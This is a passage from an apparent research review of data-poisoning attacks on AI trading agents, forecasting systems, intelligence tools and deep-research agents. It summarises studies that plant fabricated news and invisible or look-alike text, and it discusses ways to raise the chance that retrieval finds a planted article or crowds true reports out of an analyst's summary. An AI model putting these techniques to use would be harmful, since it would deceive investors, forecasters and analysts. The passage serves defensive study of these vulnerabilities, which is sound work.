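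In their September study, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 300 shares and 108 market situations, half of which included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time, nearly always the whole position. These models sold without a named source, which is another reason for caution about the fall to zero in the October study.

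The models differed more when Wang and Saxena replayed real hoaxes. All three sold in every run after a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. After the false Associated Press post of 2013, DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of runs and Gemini in 96 percent, but Luna almost always held. Luna also almost always held after the false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In both cases, its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation.

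Gemini sold in 96 percent of runs when Wang and Saxena replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", but in only 28 percent when they kept his name. When it didn't sell with the original name, it usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax, apparently because it recognised the famous story from its training data. Testing a model on well-known hoaxes can therefore make it look more sceptical than it would be about a new one.

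Neither study includes the newest flagship models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Wang and Saxena argue that traders would choose cheaper, faster models anyway, because news loses its value within minutes. That is plausible for an agent that must trade on headlines immediately, but a customer whose agent trades once a day has time to use a slower model.

### Attackers with more access

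Other researchers have given attackers more access to trading agents than a public account provides. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used software to make small changes to the figures, causes or tone of real Bitcoin news. After each round, their attacker identified which changes had affected the agent's decisions and used them more often. It could also alter part of the agent's instructions, for example to make the agent overconfident.

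Over 60 days in March and April 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67 percent), or 14 when the attacker could not alter the agent's instructions. By Liu and colleagues' definition, 69 percent of the items the agent retrieved were fake, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes this figure as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision. An attacker would need to publish a great deal to supply that much of an agent's news about Bitcoin.

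The agent earned 22.27 percent over the period with the fake news and 23.50 percent without it. Three other methods of writing fake news changed between 15 and 22 percent of its decisions and raised its return to between 40 and 53 percent. Bitcoin's price moves so much that a few changed trades can bring a large gain or loss by luck.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced the news and social media posts about selected stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs. Their trading agent could choose among about 100 US stocks and decide which tools to use. Starting with $5,000, it earned 11.59 percent in a month with genuine news, 5.26 percent with fake news and 7.81 percent with no news. The fake news cost it about $316 compared with genuine news.

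A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83 percent when given fake news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but elsewhere they report that normal result as less than 1 percent, so the effect of fake news on this agent is unclear. Their most damaging attack falsified what this agent saw of its own holdings, causing it to lose 61 percent, but an attacker would need access to the operator's system to do that.

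In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), Sua, Dong and colleagues had a group of agents trade Apple shares using data from November 2021. Planted posts made up between 15 and 75 percent of the social media posts the group read. Consistently negative posts lowered the month's return by 0.6 percentage points at the lowest proportion and 4.4 at the highest. Posts with a random mix of good and bad opinions slightly raised it. The group also read company accounts and ordinary news, and its combined forecast shifted only about half as much as the forecast of the agent that read the posts.

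This pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, but only for the same stock and month. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that negative posts might have a different effect during a long market decline, when a pessimistic agent could do well.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered genuine headlines in ways a human reader would not notice. One method replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, so that software could not match the headline to the stock. The other added invisible negative text. Their trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's score of how positive the news was. With unaltered headlines, it started with $1 million and earned 19.22 percent over 14 months.

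Each trial altered the headlines about one stock on one day. The look-alike letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and the invisible text by 3.18. The largest reduction was 17.7 points, when Tesla headlines were altered on February 28, 2024. Rizvani and colleagues call this a loss of annual return in their abstract, but they measured it over the full 14 months.

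Altering one day's headlines can have such a large effect because it changes how much money the system has for every later trade. The effect can also be positive, as when look-alike letters in headlines about Nvidia on February 29 raised the final return by 4.58 points. The average loss is better evidence than either extreme, although all the trials use the same price history.

### Why the success rates have no common scale

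Success rates in these studies range from 27 to 100 percent, but they cannot be used to rank attacks or agents because the attackers had different capabilities and the researchers defined success differently.

| Study | What the attacker could do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, October | Post one item, with no feedback | Changes to separate decisions: 62% on average, 100% for the two strongest items |
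| Liu and colleagues | Rewrite news daily, learn from results and alter some instructions | Changes to daily Bitcoin decisions: 27% |
| Yan and colleagues | Replace news and posts about selected stocks | Return over one month |
| Sua and colleagues | Supply 15–75% of the posts read | Changes in forecasts and in return over one month |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one day's headlines about one stock | At least one changed action in 100% of trials with look-alike letters; return over 14 months |

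An attack's success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per decision or across a series of decisions. If a false item has a 20 percent chance of changing each of ten independent decisions, the success rate per decision is 20 percent, but the chance that at least one decision changes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A researcher could report either figure for the same agent and attack.

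A single false story can also affect later decisions. If false news on Monday makes an agent sell its Bitcoin, the agent cannot sell the same Bitcoin on Tuesday, so Tuesday's decision may differ even without more false news. Wang and Saxena's main test avoids this effect by treating each decision separately. In Liu and colleagues' 60-day run, some of the 16 changed decisions may have resulted from earlier ones.

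The rates also differ because of how the results were selected. Wang and Saxena's 100 percent is for the best two of 25 items, whereas Liu and colleagues' 27 percent is the average for a complete system over two months. The lower figure does not mean that a more powerful attacker does worse.

None of the rates includes the chance that an ordinary post never reaches a working agent's news feed.

### From orders to market prices

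Wang and Saxena's October study also tests what happens to an account after the agent follows false news. The agent traded six stocks over two months of historical daily prices, using $10,000 of its owner's money and up to $10,000 in borrowed money. A false piece of good news led it to commit roughly $16,000. This amount is the induced order flow, the trading that would not have happened without the planted item.

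The planted news determined which way the agent traded, but whether its owner lost money depended on later prices. A single false item barely affected the account's final value. Daily false good news left accounts $1,309 better off on average than accounts with ordinary news, mostly because shares of the chipmaker Micron rose. Daily false bad news left them $309 worse off.

Daily prices are a poor way to study a hoax that may last minutes. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agent's order went through when the market next opened. The simulated news contained no denial, but a real company would probably have denied a false report of its chief executive's arrest by then, as United Airlines and the White House denied false reports within half an hour. An agent that trades within minutes could act before a denial, but it is hard to estimate from daily prices what it would pay or receive.

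Historical prices also stay the same no matter how much the agent buys. That assumption is reasonable for one $16,000 order in Apple, but not for thousands of orders at once. If all 150,000 of Robinhood's agent accounts placed such an order for one stock, the orders would total $2.4 billion. If only 1 percent of the accounts had agents that followed that stock, read the false item and traded without a customer's approval, the total would be $24 million. Nobody has published the share of accounts that meet these conditions.

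Wang and Saxena's September study adds the missing effect on prices, but only in a simulated market. It has one stock, worth $100, and each agent owns 300 shares. The price changes every second according to this rule:

price change = effect per share × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

In calm trading, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so an agent that sells its 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. This effect can grow fivefold when prices swing sharply. Other traders buy when the price falls below $100, at 80 shares a second for every dollar below that level.

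Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a price drop of at least 5 percent within the hour. After the false report of an accounting investigation, the price crashed in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents using DeepSeek, 92 percent of runs with 200, and every run with 300. With 400 agents, the price fell by nearly 10 percent on average before recovering.

The speed of the selling matters more than the number of shares. Those 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares within about four minutes, faster than the other traders bought. When a single seller spread the same number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6 percent.

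That result depends on the agents acting together, and varying their behavior raised the number needed to cause a crash. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents different schedules, ranging from one decision a minute to one every ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13 percent of runs and 600 did so in 97 percent. Using five different investing styles reduced the crash rate for 200 agents from 92 to 4 percent, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

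Using different models did not always provide that variety. After the report of an investigation, markets with a mixture of the three models crashed about as often as markets with DeepSeek alone. But the false Associated Press post had no effect in a market where every agent used Luna, because those agents almost never sold. How similarly agents act depends on the news they read as well as their models.

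The simulated stock is thinly traded, and with five times as many buyers and sellers, it took about 1,500 agents to make a crash certain. That is only 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts, as Wang and Saxena point out, but all 1,500 would have to own the same stock and react to the same item within minutes. A real crash might take fewer agents, because the simulated buyers always know that the stock is worth $100, whereas real buyers might hesitate until the company denied the story. It might take more if real buyers stepped in faster than the simulated ones.

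These experiments show that false news can change a trading agent's orders, and that enough similar orders could move a small stock. None of them includes a planted story that led customers' agents to move a real price. Such a case might be hard to recognise. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of manipulated inputs do not record which items each decision used and where they came from. If brokers keep no such record either, an investigator could see that thousands of agents had sold, but not whether they had read the false story or only followed the falling price.

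## Fabricated news and forecasting systems

A forecasting system produces a probability instead of an order, so researchers can measure how far a false article moves the estimate and, once the outcome is known, how wrong the estimate was.

### From news to a probability

Many research systems, including Lu and Zhang's, use a design from Halawi, Zhang and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) to search for, rate and summarise articles. A language model first splits the question into smaller ones and turns them into search queries. If the question is whether the battery maker will meet its delivery target, the queries might cover its factories, its suppliers and last quarter's deliveries. After reading the summaries, the forecasting model writes several forecasts with reasons, and the system combines them into one probability.

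The method of combining forecasts affects how much a planted article can shift the result. Suppose five forecasts are 20, 25, 30, 80 and 85 percent, and the last two relied on a false report. Their average is 48 percent, but their median (the middle value) is only 30 percent. Lu and Zhang used the median of five forecasts, but all five were based on the same retrieved articles, so a planted article could mislead all of them.

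The AIA Forecaster, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, averages its ten agents' forecasts and then moves the result away from 50 percent, because language models tend to be too cautious, as Alur, Stadie and colleagues explain in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). For an average forecast p, the adjusted forecast is:

adjusted forecast = p^1.73 ÷ (p^1.73 + (1 − p)^1.73)

The adjustment turns an average of 70 percent into 81 percent, and 30 percent into 19 percent. If a false article raises the average from 30 to 70 percent, the final forecast rises from 19 to 81 percent. The adjustment never moves a forecast across 50 percent, but it makes a forecast distorted by false news look more certain.

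Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a system gives the battery maker an 80 percent chance of meeting its target and the company succeeds, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the company fails, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

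Turning off a forecasting system's search would keep planted articles out but make its forecasts much less accurate. On 64 live prediction markets, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50 percent.

With search, the best AI systems have become very good at forecasting. On ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, several are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The comparison relies on extrapolation because the human forecasts date from 2024.

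### Five hundred questions and small models

In September 2026 Lu and Zhang tested forecasters built on two small open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They took 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and let the forecasters search an archive of 17.4 million news articles for coverage from the 60 days before each forecast. Then they added false articles that supported a chosen answer.

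A forecast counted as flipped if it crossed 50 percent to the attacker's side, so only forecasts that started on the other side were eligible. One article arguing for "yes" flipped 56 percent of the eligible forecasts and raised the probability by an average of 13 percentage points. Five articles flipped 74 percent and ten flipped 89 percent.

Some forecasts would have flipped without the false articles. When Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice with no planted articles, 12 percent of its forecasts changed sides. Adding five neutral articles per question, which covered the subject without favouring either answer, flipped 30 percent of forecasts from "no" to "yes". Five false articles flipped 74 percent, so only about 44 percentage points of that effect come from their arguments. Lu and Zhang did not test a single neutral article, but one false article flipped 56 percent of forecasts,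 well above the rate for even five neutral ones.

Neutral articles raised the forecasts because these small models treated news coverage itself as a sign that something would happen. The average forecast was 20 percent with no articles and 46 percent with three to five.

The control may also have been less neutral than intended. One question asked whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. The neutral article reported subpoenas and a past reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion, both of which would worry a careful reader. Subtracting the effect of such articles could understate the effect of the false ones.

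The Tether question also produced one of the largest changes. Five false articles raised the forecast from 15 to 95 percent. Tether did not become insolvent, so the Brier score for that question worsened from 0.02 to 0.90. One of the articles reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy, which would nearly settle the question if it were true. The forecaster's mistake was accepting this report, since anyone who accepted it would have good reason to give a high probability.

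These were weak forecasters even without an attack. Only 15 percent of the questions resolved "yes", and answering 15 percent every time would have scored 0.127. None of the forecasters did that well. The best one with access to news scored 0.184, compared with 0.074 for prediction-market prices. A model that overreacts to ordinary coverage is probably easier to mislead than a good forecaster, so the 56 percent figure may not apply to stronger systems.

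### Publisher labels and stricter selection

The publisher labels in Lu and Zhang's test barely affected the forecasts. Five false articles raised the probability by 21.5 percentage points when attributed to major news agencies, 21.2 when attributed to obscure websites and 21.4 when attributed to the archive's most frequent publishers.

The forecaster never took the publisher into account in its written reasoning. One likely reason is that the system summarises each article before forecasting, and the instructions for the summaries cover specific facts and figures relevant to the question, but not the source or its reliability. The publisher label may therefore have been lost before the model made its forecast. If so, the result reflects the system's design more than a language model's ability to tell a news agency from an unknown blog.

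Stricter selection of articles made the forecaster more accurate when there was no attack but easier to mislead. The looser version kept up to ten articles rated at least 4 out of 6 for relevance, and the stricter one kept up to five rated at least 5. The stricter version also had instructions to distrust speculation and single-source reports. Its Brier score without an attack was 0.184, compared with 0.250 for the looser version.

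The planted articles were written for the exact question, so they passed the stricter test while much of the genuine coverage failed it. With five planted articles, about 3.7 of the five articles that the stricter version kept were false (74 percent), compared with 4.1 of ten in the looser version (41 percent). After subtracting the effect of neutral articles, the planted ones moved the stricter version's forecasts by 22 points and the looser version's by 18. The share of flipped forecasts hardly differed (77 and 74 percent). The two versions also had different instructions, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference, but the mix of articles each version kept makes the rule the most plausible cause.

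An operator who reads the system's explanation can often see which article it relied on, but this helps only if the operator checks whether the cited event happened. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a model trained specifically for forecasting one misleading article on each of 489 questions. In 81 percent of cases, the article changed the forecast and the explanation cited it. In another 15 percent, the model mentioned the article but resisted it. The article changed the forecast without appearing in the explanation in only 2.5 percent of cases.

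### What newer models do with an article they have read

Stronger models did not solve the problem. In November 2026 Zhang and Stadie tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers wrote one false article for each of 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. The stock articles reported an invented event but no price or forecast, so the model had to work out the consequences.

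To measure how often a model follows an article it has read, the researchers placed the article first among five passages. Of the forecasts that had disagreed with the article, 82 percent reversed on stocks and 74 percent on prediction markets. On stocks, the rate ranged from 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97 percent for Grok 4.20. The rates for the four models tested on prediction markets were all between 73 and 77 percent.

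Random variation explains little of this. When Zhang and Stadie repeated stock forecasts without any false article, 17 percent of the forecasts that had opposed the attacker's side switched to it, compared with 5 percent on prediction markets. More stock forecasts switched because many were close to zero, where a tiny change reverses the direction.

They also placed a genuine article in the same position. It changed 22 percent of stock decisions and 17 percent of prediction-market forecasts, compared with 64 and 52 percent for the false article. These figures count changes in any direction, so they are not reversal rates. Zhang and Stadie rightly conclude that the invented claim matters much more than the presence of a new document. But the comparison does not show that an article influences models more because it is false. The false articles reported dramatic events chosen to move the forecast,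 and most genuine news is not dramatic. A real article about an equally large event might have had just as much effect.

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026), genuine but slanted coverage changed forecasts much less than an invented event can. Giving three models English-language news, a war map and traders' comments raised their average estimates that Russia would capture particular Ukrainian places by up to 2.4 percentage points. When the material raised an estimate, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72 percent of the time, judged mainly against later market prices. Although the effect is smaller, slanted coverage can affect every question on the subject without anyone planting anything.

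The subject also mattered. A false article reversed 88 percent of the political forecasts it opposed and 83 percent of the economic ones, but only 51 percent of those about sports. Zhang and Stadie do not establish why. One possibility is that a team's past results give the model a firmer basis for a forecast, whereas an invented resignation or policy decision can settle a political question by itself.

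### Why wide searches find the article

All these rates assume the model has read the article. To measure how often systems would find it, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. Of five simple systems that made one forecast from a handful of passages, four found the article in only 2 to 4 percent of runs on stock questions. The fifth, which combined keyword search with meaning-based search, found it in 15 percent.

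For that fifth system, 76 percent of opposed forecasts reversed when the search found the article and 20 percent did so when it had not. The overall reversal rate should therefore be roughly:

0.15 × 0.76 + 0.85 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28, or 28 percent

About 17 of those 28 percentage points come from runs in which the model never saw the false article. Someone who looked only at the final reversal rate would greatly overestimate the article's effect.

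On questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the simple system found the false article in only 5 percent of runs, because the archive held many genuine price reports that ranked higher. But models that had read the article reversed 88 percent of the forecasts it contradicted. These figures are rough because there were only 19 such questions.

Zhang and Stadie then rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Grok system averages eight forecasts made with access to web search, posts on X and a programming tool. On 60 stock questions, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster found the false article in 88 percent of runs and the rebuilt Grok system in 90 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best simple system.

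One would expect most of this gap from the larger number of searches. If ten agents each had an independent 17 percent chance of finding the article, at least one would find it 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Real searches overlap, but each agent can run up to six and word them differently. One search may cover Disney's earnings, another its regulators and a third its theme parks, and the article has to match only one search to be found.

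The wording of the planted articles mattered for the same reason. Adding seven paraphrased copies of an article raised the simple system's exposure only from 21 to 28 percent, because the copies competed for the same query. In a separate test, four articles that covered the invented event from different angles raised its exposure from 25 to 59 percent.

### Why 90 percent exposure does not mean 90 percent reversal

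Finding the article usually did not reverse the final forecast. In this table, the first figure in each pair is the share of runs that found the article, and the second is the share of opposed forecasts that ended on the attacker's side.

| Subject | Simple system | Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | Rebuilt Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17%, 33% | 88%, 33% | 90%, 41% |
| Sports | 23%, 16% | 88%, 22% | 85%, 26% |
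| Politics | 33%, 31% | 98%, 63% | 97%, 74% |
| Economic releases | 28%, 30% | 89%, 46% | 83%, 57% |

A run counts as exposed if any agent finds the article, but the final forecast depends on all of the agents. Suppose ten agents expect a share price to rise by 1 percent, and three of them find a false article and now expect a 2 percent fall. The average forecast is still a rise of 0.1 percent. If a fourth agent finds the article, the average becomes a fall of 0.2 percent.

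The Grok system's results fit this explanation. When Zhang and Stadie put the article into the first search result in all eight runs, 93 percent of opposed stock forecasts reversed. When the system ran its own searches, 41 percent reversed, probably because only some of the runs had found the article. Each agent also reads more genuine news than a simple system does, which further weakens the article's effect.

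The choice of model mattered more than how the system combined its forecasts. When the article was in every agent's first search result, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54 percent of opposed stock forecasts running on Gemini, GPT and GLM, but 96 percent running on Grok 4.20. The Grok system reversed 60 percent when it ran on Gemini, GPT and GLM. Because the two systems used different models in the last two columns of the table, those columns do not show that the AIA Forecaster has the safer design.

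On stocks, the simple system and the AIA Forecaster both had a final reversal rate of 33 percent. The simple system rarely found the article, so most of its reversals were random. The AIA Forecaster usually found it, and averaging ten forecasts should reduce random variation. On politics, where random reversals were rare, the more elaborate systems were about twice as vulnerable as the simple one.

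The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did not correct the problem, although the supervisor had slightly improved accuracy in tests by Alur and colleagues. In the rebuilt system, it overruled the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards what the false article suggested. The supervisor's own searches had found the article in all 11 cases.

### Two false articles that disagree

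Some attackers may only want to make a forecast useless. To test this kind of attack, Zhang and Stadie gave the simple systems two false articles that supported opposite conclusions about the same stock. They expected the model to predict little or no movement.

False articles made the forecasts larger even when two of them contradicted each other. Without false articles, 68 percent of the forecasts on these 41 questions were too small for a trader to act on. That share fell to 30 percent with one false article and was 31 percent with two opposing ones. With both articles, the typical forecast was nearly twice as large as with neither, but the attacker no longer controlled its direction. Forecasts agreed with the original false article 86 percent of the time when it appeared alone and 44 percent when the opposing article appeared too.

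One pair of articles claimed that the chipmaker Texas Instruments had won a huge contract with Apple and that the US government was suing it for price-fixing. The model had predicted that the shares would rise by 0.6 percent over five days. It changed this to a 4 percent rise when the contract was listed first and a 6.5 percent fall when the lawsuit was listed first. This case was extreme, and the order usually made only a small difference.

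In 83 percent of cases, the models' written explanations mentioned that the articles disagreed, but each of the 614 explanations gave a definite direction. In the AIA Forecaster, agents that chose opposite sides partly cancelled each other out, but even there the share of forecasts too small to act on was lower with the false articles (61 percent) than without them (76 percent).

The instructions may have contributed to this result. They told the model never to refuse a numerical answer and asked for a single expected return. Someone who believed both reports might expect a large move without knowing its direction, and could not express that in one number. The format does not fully explain the result, because the model could still have answered close to zero, as it often did without false articles. But "confident" here means a large predicted move. The experiment did not measure how sure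 the model was, and a format that allowed a range might reveal more doubt.

### How average accuracy hides the harm

An operator may not be able to detect a successful attack by checking whether forecasts get worse. On the 183 stock questions, the models predicted the correct direction 48 percent of the time without false articles and 52 percent with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

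Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent on the 87 questions where the false article pointed to the wrong answer, and rose from 46 to 86 percent on the 96 where it happened to point to the right one. The attacker wrote the articles before the outcomes were known and guessed correctly about half the time, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

The operator is still worse off, because the forecasts now depend on what the attacker wants. An attacker who already holds shares in a company can publish fabricated good news about it and nothing about other companies. The operator would then buy the shares when it suits the attacker, and the system's record would still look normal.

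An attack can even improve a forecaster's measured accuracy. Most of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved "no", and five false articles per question arguing for "no" improved the looser forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. Articles arguing for "yes" worsened it to 0.451. Average accuracy therefore hides the harm only if the attacker's claims turn out true often enough. An attacker who always promoted unlikely events would clearly worsen the average score if they attacked enough questions.

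A few attacks can also be hard to notice in an average over many questions. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.10 on 1,000 questions, and an attacker raises the score on ten of them to 0.80. The overall score rises only to 0.107, which looks like ordinary variation, even though the operator may have had the most money at stake on those ten questions.

### Frozen archives and missing denials

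Both teams used archives that stayed fixed while the forecasters searched them, and neither published false articles on the web. This avoided misleading the public but left out much of what would happen after a real hoax.

The experiments' largest omission is a denial of the fabricated story. One of Zhang and Stadie's articles invented a $2.5 billion fine against Disney, and the Grok system's five-day forecast changed from a rise of 1.4 percent to a fall of 2.4 percent. Outside an experiment, Disney or the regulator would probably deny such a story within hours. Running the AIA Forecaster again the next day would cost about 26 cents per question, and its searches might then find the denial. The experiment with opposing articles is a poor substitute for testing a denial, because those articles added a competing event instead of stating that the original one had never happened.

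On a separate set of ForecastBench questions about stocks, a false article reversed 72 percent of the seven-day forecasts it opposed but 54 percent of the 30-day ones. The gap could be wider in practice, since a month leaves far more time for corrections.

The rebuilt systems also differ from the originals. Zhang and Stadie replaced the systems' web searches with archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages, where a false article has few competitors. The real AIA Forecaster combines a commercial search service with Bridgewater's own collection of high-quality news, where an outsider would find it harder to plant an article. Stadie co-wrote both the original technical report and the attack study, so a basic misunderstanding of the design is unlikely, but the 88 percent exposure rate was measured on the rebuilt version.

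The small archive probably does not fully explain the high exposure. Lu and Zhang's forecasters searched a far larger archive and still retrieved planted articles 84 percent of the time. But they searched by meaning alone, without the reputation signals that web search engines use, so neither study gives a reliable rate for the open web.

The articles were also better than a careless attacker's would be. For the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie kept only articles that moved a separate test model in the intended direction, and a person reviewed every article before the experiments. An attacker could do the same with little effort, but the results do not show the effect of an average piece of fake news.

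Some working systems have a check that neither study tested. The forecasting company Cassi compares its forecasts with prediction-market prices and has a language model review large disagreements, according to Bastani and colleagues. This could expose a false article that only the forecasting system had read. It would help much less if traders had also read the article and already moved the market price.

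## Intelligence, cybersecurity and disease monitors

Unlike forecasts, which are scored once the outcome is known, analysts' morning summaries, warnings about new malware and outbreak alerts get no published score, so outsiders have little chance of noticing when planted content has distorted one. In most of the uses officials have described, a person still reviews the software's output but increasingly sees only what the software has selected.

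### What intelligence agencies leave to software

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI would help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for analysts to review, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One (2026). The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Ellis expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

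The CIA's first fully AI-written report is weak evidence that a web page can already shape a CIA assessment without anyone reading the page. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the technology mainly as a way to analyse material collected by human spies and their tools, and that material is much harder for an outsider to contaminate than the web.

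Software processes public material at an earlier stage. Ewbank's paper for the Aspen Institute (2024) lists sorting, translation and transcription among the CIA's uses of AI. An analyst who cannot read the original language depends on the translation to notice that a source sounds odd. The National Security Agency also wants AI to help its analysts search large data collections. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief said tasks that take days or weeks would go "much faster".

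In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) writes that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate. That is difficult if they have only a paragraph condensed from forty web pages.

### Deceiving an analyst through a summary

During the Second World War, British planners persuaded Germany to expect the Allied invasion at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Commanders have often hesitated to try such deception, according to War on the Rocks, because it uses up resources and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Planting text takes far fewer resources, but it can still backfire, because an analyst who recognises a fabricated report learns what somebody wanted them to believe.

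When software selects what an analyst reads, a deceiver can also hide a true report without publishing anything false. Suppose a tool shows the analyst the ten most relevant of 300 new articles about a border region, and genuine reports of troop trains rank eighth and ninth. The deceiver could push both out of the top ten by publishing three articles about a training exercise, possibly a real one, that closely match the analyst's question. The analyst would then see no mention of the trains and have no contradiction to investigate.

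Agreement between analysts is also less informative when they use the same software. Two people who reach the same conclusion from different newspapers provide some confirmation that is missing when both read the same summary. Checks on secret intelligence have a similar problem. Analysts have traditionally used open sources to validate other information, according to ORF's *Counter-OSINT and Its Implications for India's Security Strategy*, a paper from an Indian think tank. If a deceiver has planted supporting articles, a misleading tip from an informant will seem to pass that check.

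The main handicap of deceiving an intelligence agency through a web page is that the publisher usually cannot see what the agency does with it. The British, by contrast, could read decoded German messages to find out whether their story had worked.

*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source material. A source told Starks that the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks. The report describes exposed data, not planted content. But Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress pointed out that anyone who sees what analysts search for learns their priorities and blind spots. An outsider would otherwise have to guess both before planting a page.

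### Documented deception and scenarios

Public information may have misled the Russian army during Ukraine's 2022 counter-offensive. Ukrainian officials talked openly that summer about an attack in the south, Russia moved troops there, and in September Ukraine broke through in the north-east. The southern offensive was also real, so it is hard to say how much of the talk was deception. Mitchell (2024), in *Assessing Deception Projection via OSINT*, used the campaign to study how well open sources can be used to spread a deception. The case concerns what commanders believed and does not establish that an AI summary misled anyone.

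Much of the writing about AI still offers arguments rather than documented cases. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that US military platforms fed with scraped web data could make recommendations based on events that never happened, such as troop deployments shown in fake satellite images. He writes that this is "happening now", but his examples are of Chinese influence campaigns, not of a US system that reached a wrong conclusion. He recommends that soldiers and researchers on the ground supply regular written assessments, which would at least give the software a source that the public cannot edit. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports similar warnings from US officials.

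There is no publicly confirmed case of planted content causing an intelligence agency's AI tool to mislead its analysts. *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered poisoned models in its own systems. Agencies have good reasons to keep such a discovery secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. Tests under adversarial conditions also remain largely absent, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field.

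### Research agents as a public stand-in

Outsiders cannot experiment on the CIA's tools, but they can experiment on deep-research agents, which also condense many searches into a report. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of planted comments, between 22 and 37 percent of all reports named the planted product or business, counting the runs in which the altered text never reached the agent:

| Agent | Altered text reached the agent | Report then named the planted product or business | All reports that named it |
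|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The differences come partly from how each agent handles search results. Co-STORM stores every search snippet, so it cited the altered page every time the page was retrieved. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each part of its report, so it left out the planted text more often. Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33 and 46 percent.

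In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of short snippets. The planted text made up less than 4 percent of what they retrieved, but when it reached the agent, 30 to 53 percent of the reports still named the product or business. As with the trading agent, genuine text that doesn't contradict a false claim gives limited protection.

Results varied widely by subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in every STORM report for which the agent had received the altered text, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in none. These extremes are rough because there were only about 16 questions per subject. On weight-loss supplements, the altered text never reached any of the agents, because hardly any comment pages came up repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites dominate those searches.

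Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a considerable advantage by first recording which pages each agent retrieved, then altering the one retrieved most often. A real attacker could run similar searches on Google but would have to guess which pages the agent uses. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now outdated.

Commercial agents may be harder to reach this way. Only 3 of 748 citations by OpenAI's Deep Research were to user-written pages, compared with 623 of 5,157 (12 percent) by Google's Gemini Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either system, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. An agent may also read pages that it doesn't cite, so OpenAI's low figure is encouraging but doesn't prove that its agent is resistant.

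Most of the questions were about shopping and services. The answer to an analyst's question about a village near a front line might depend just as heavily on a few local forums, but the analyst might also have satellite images to check the posts against.

### False threat reports

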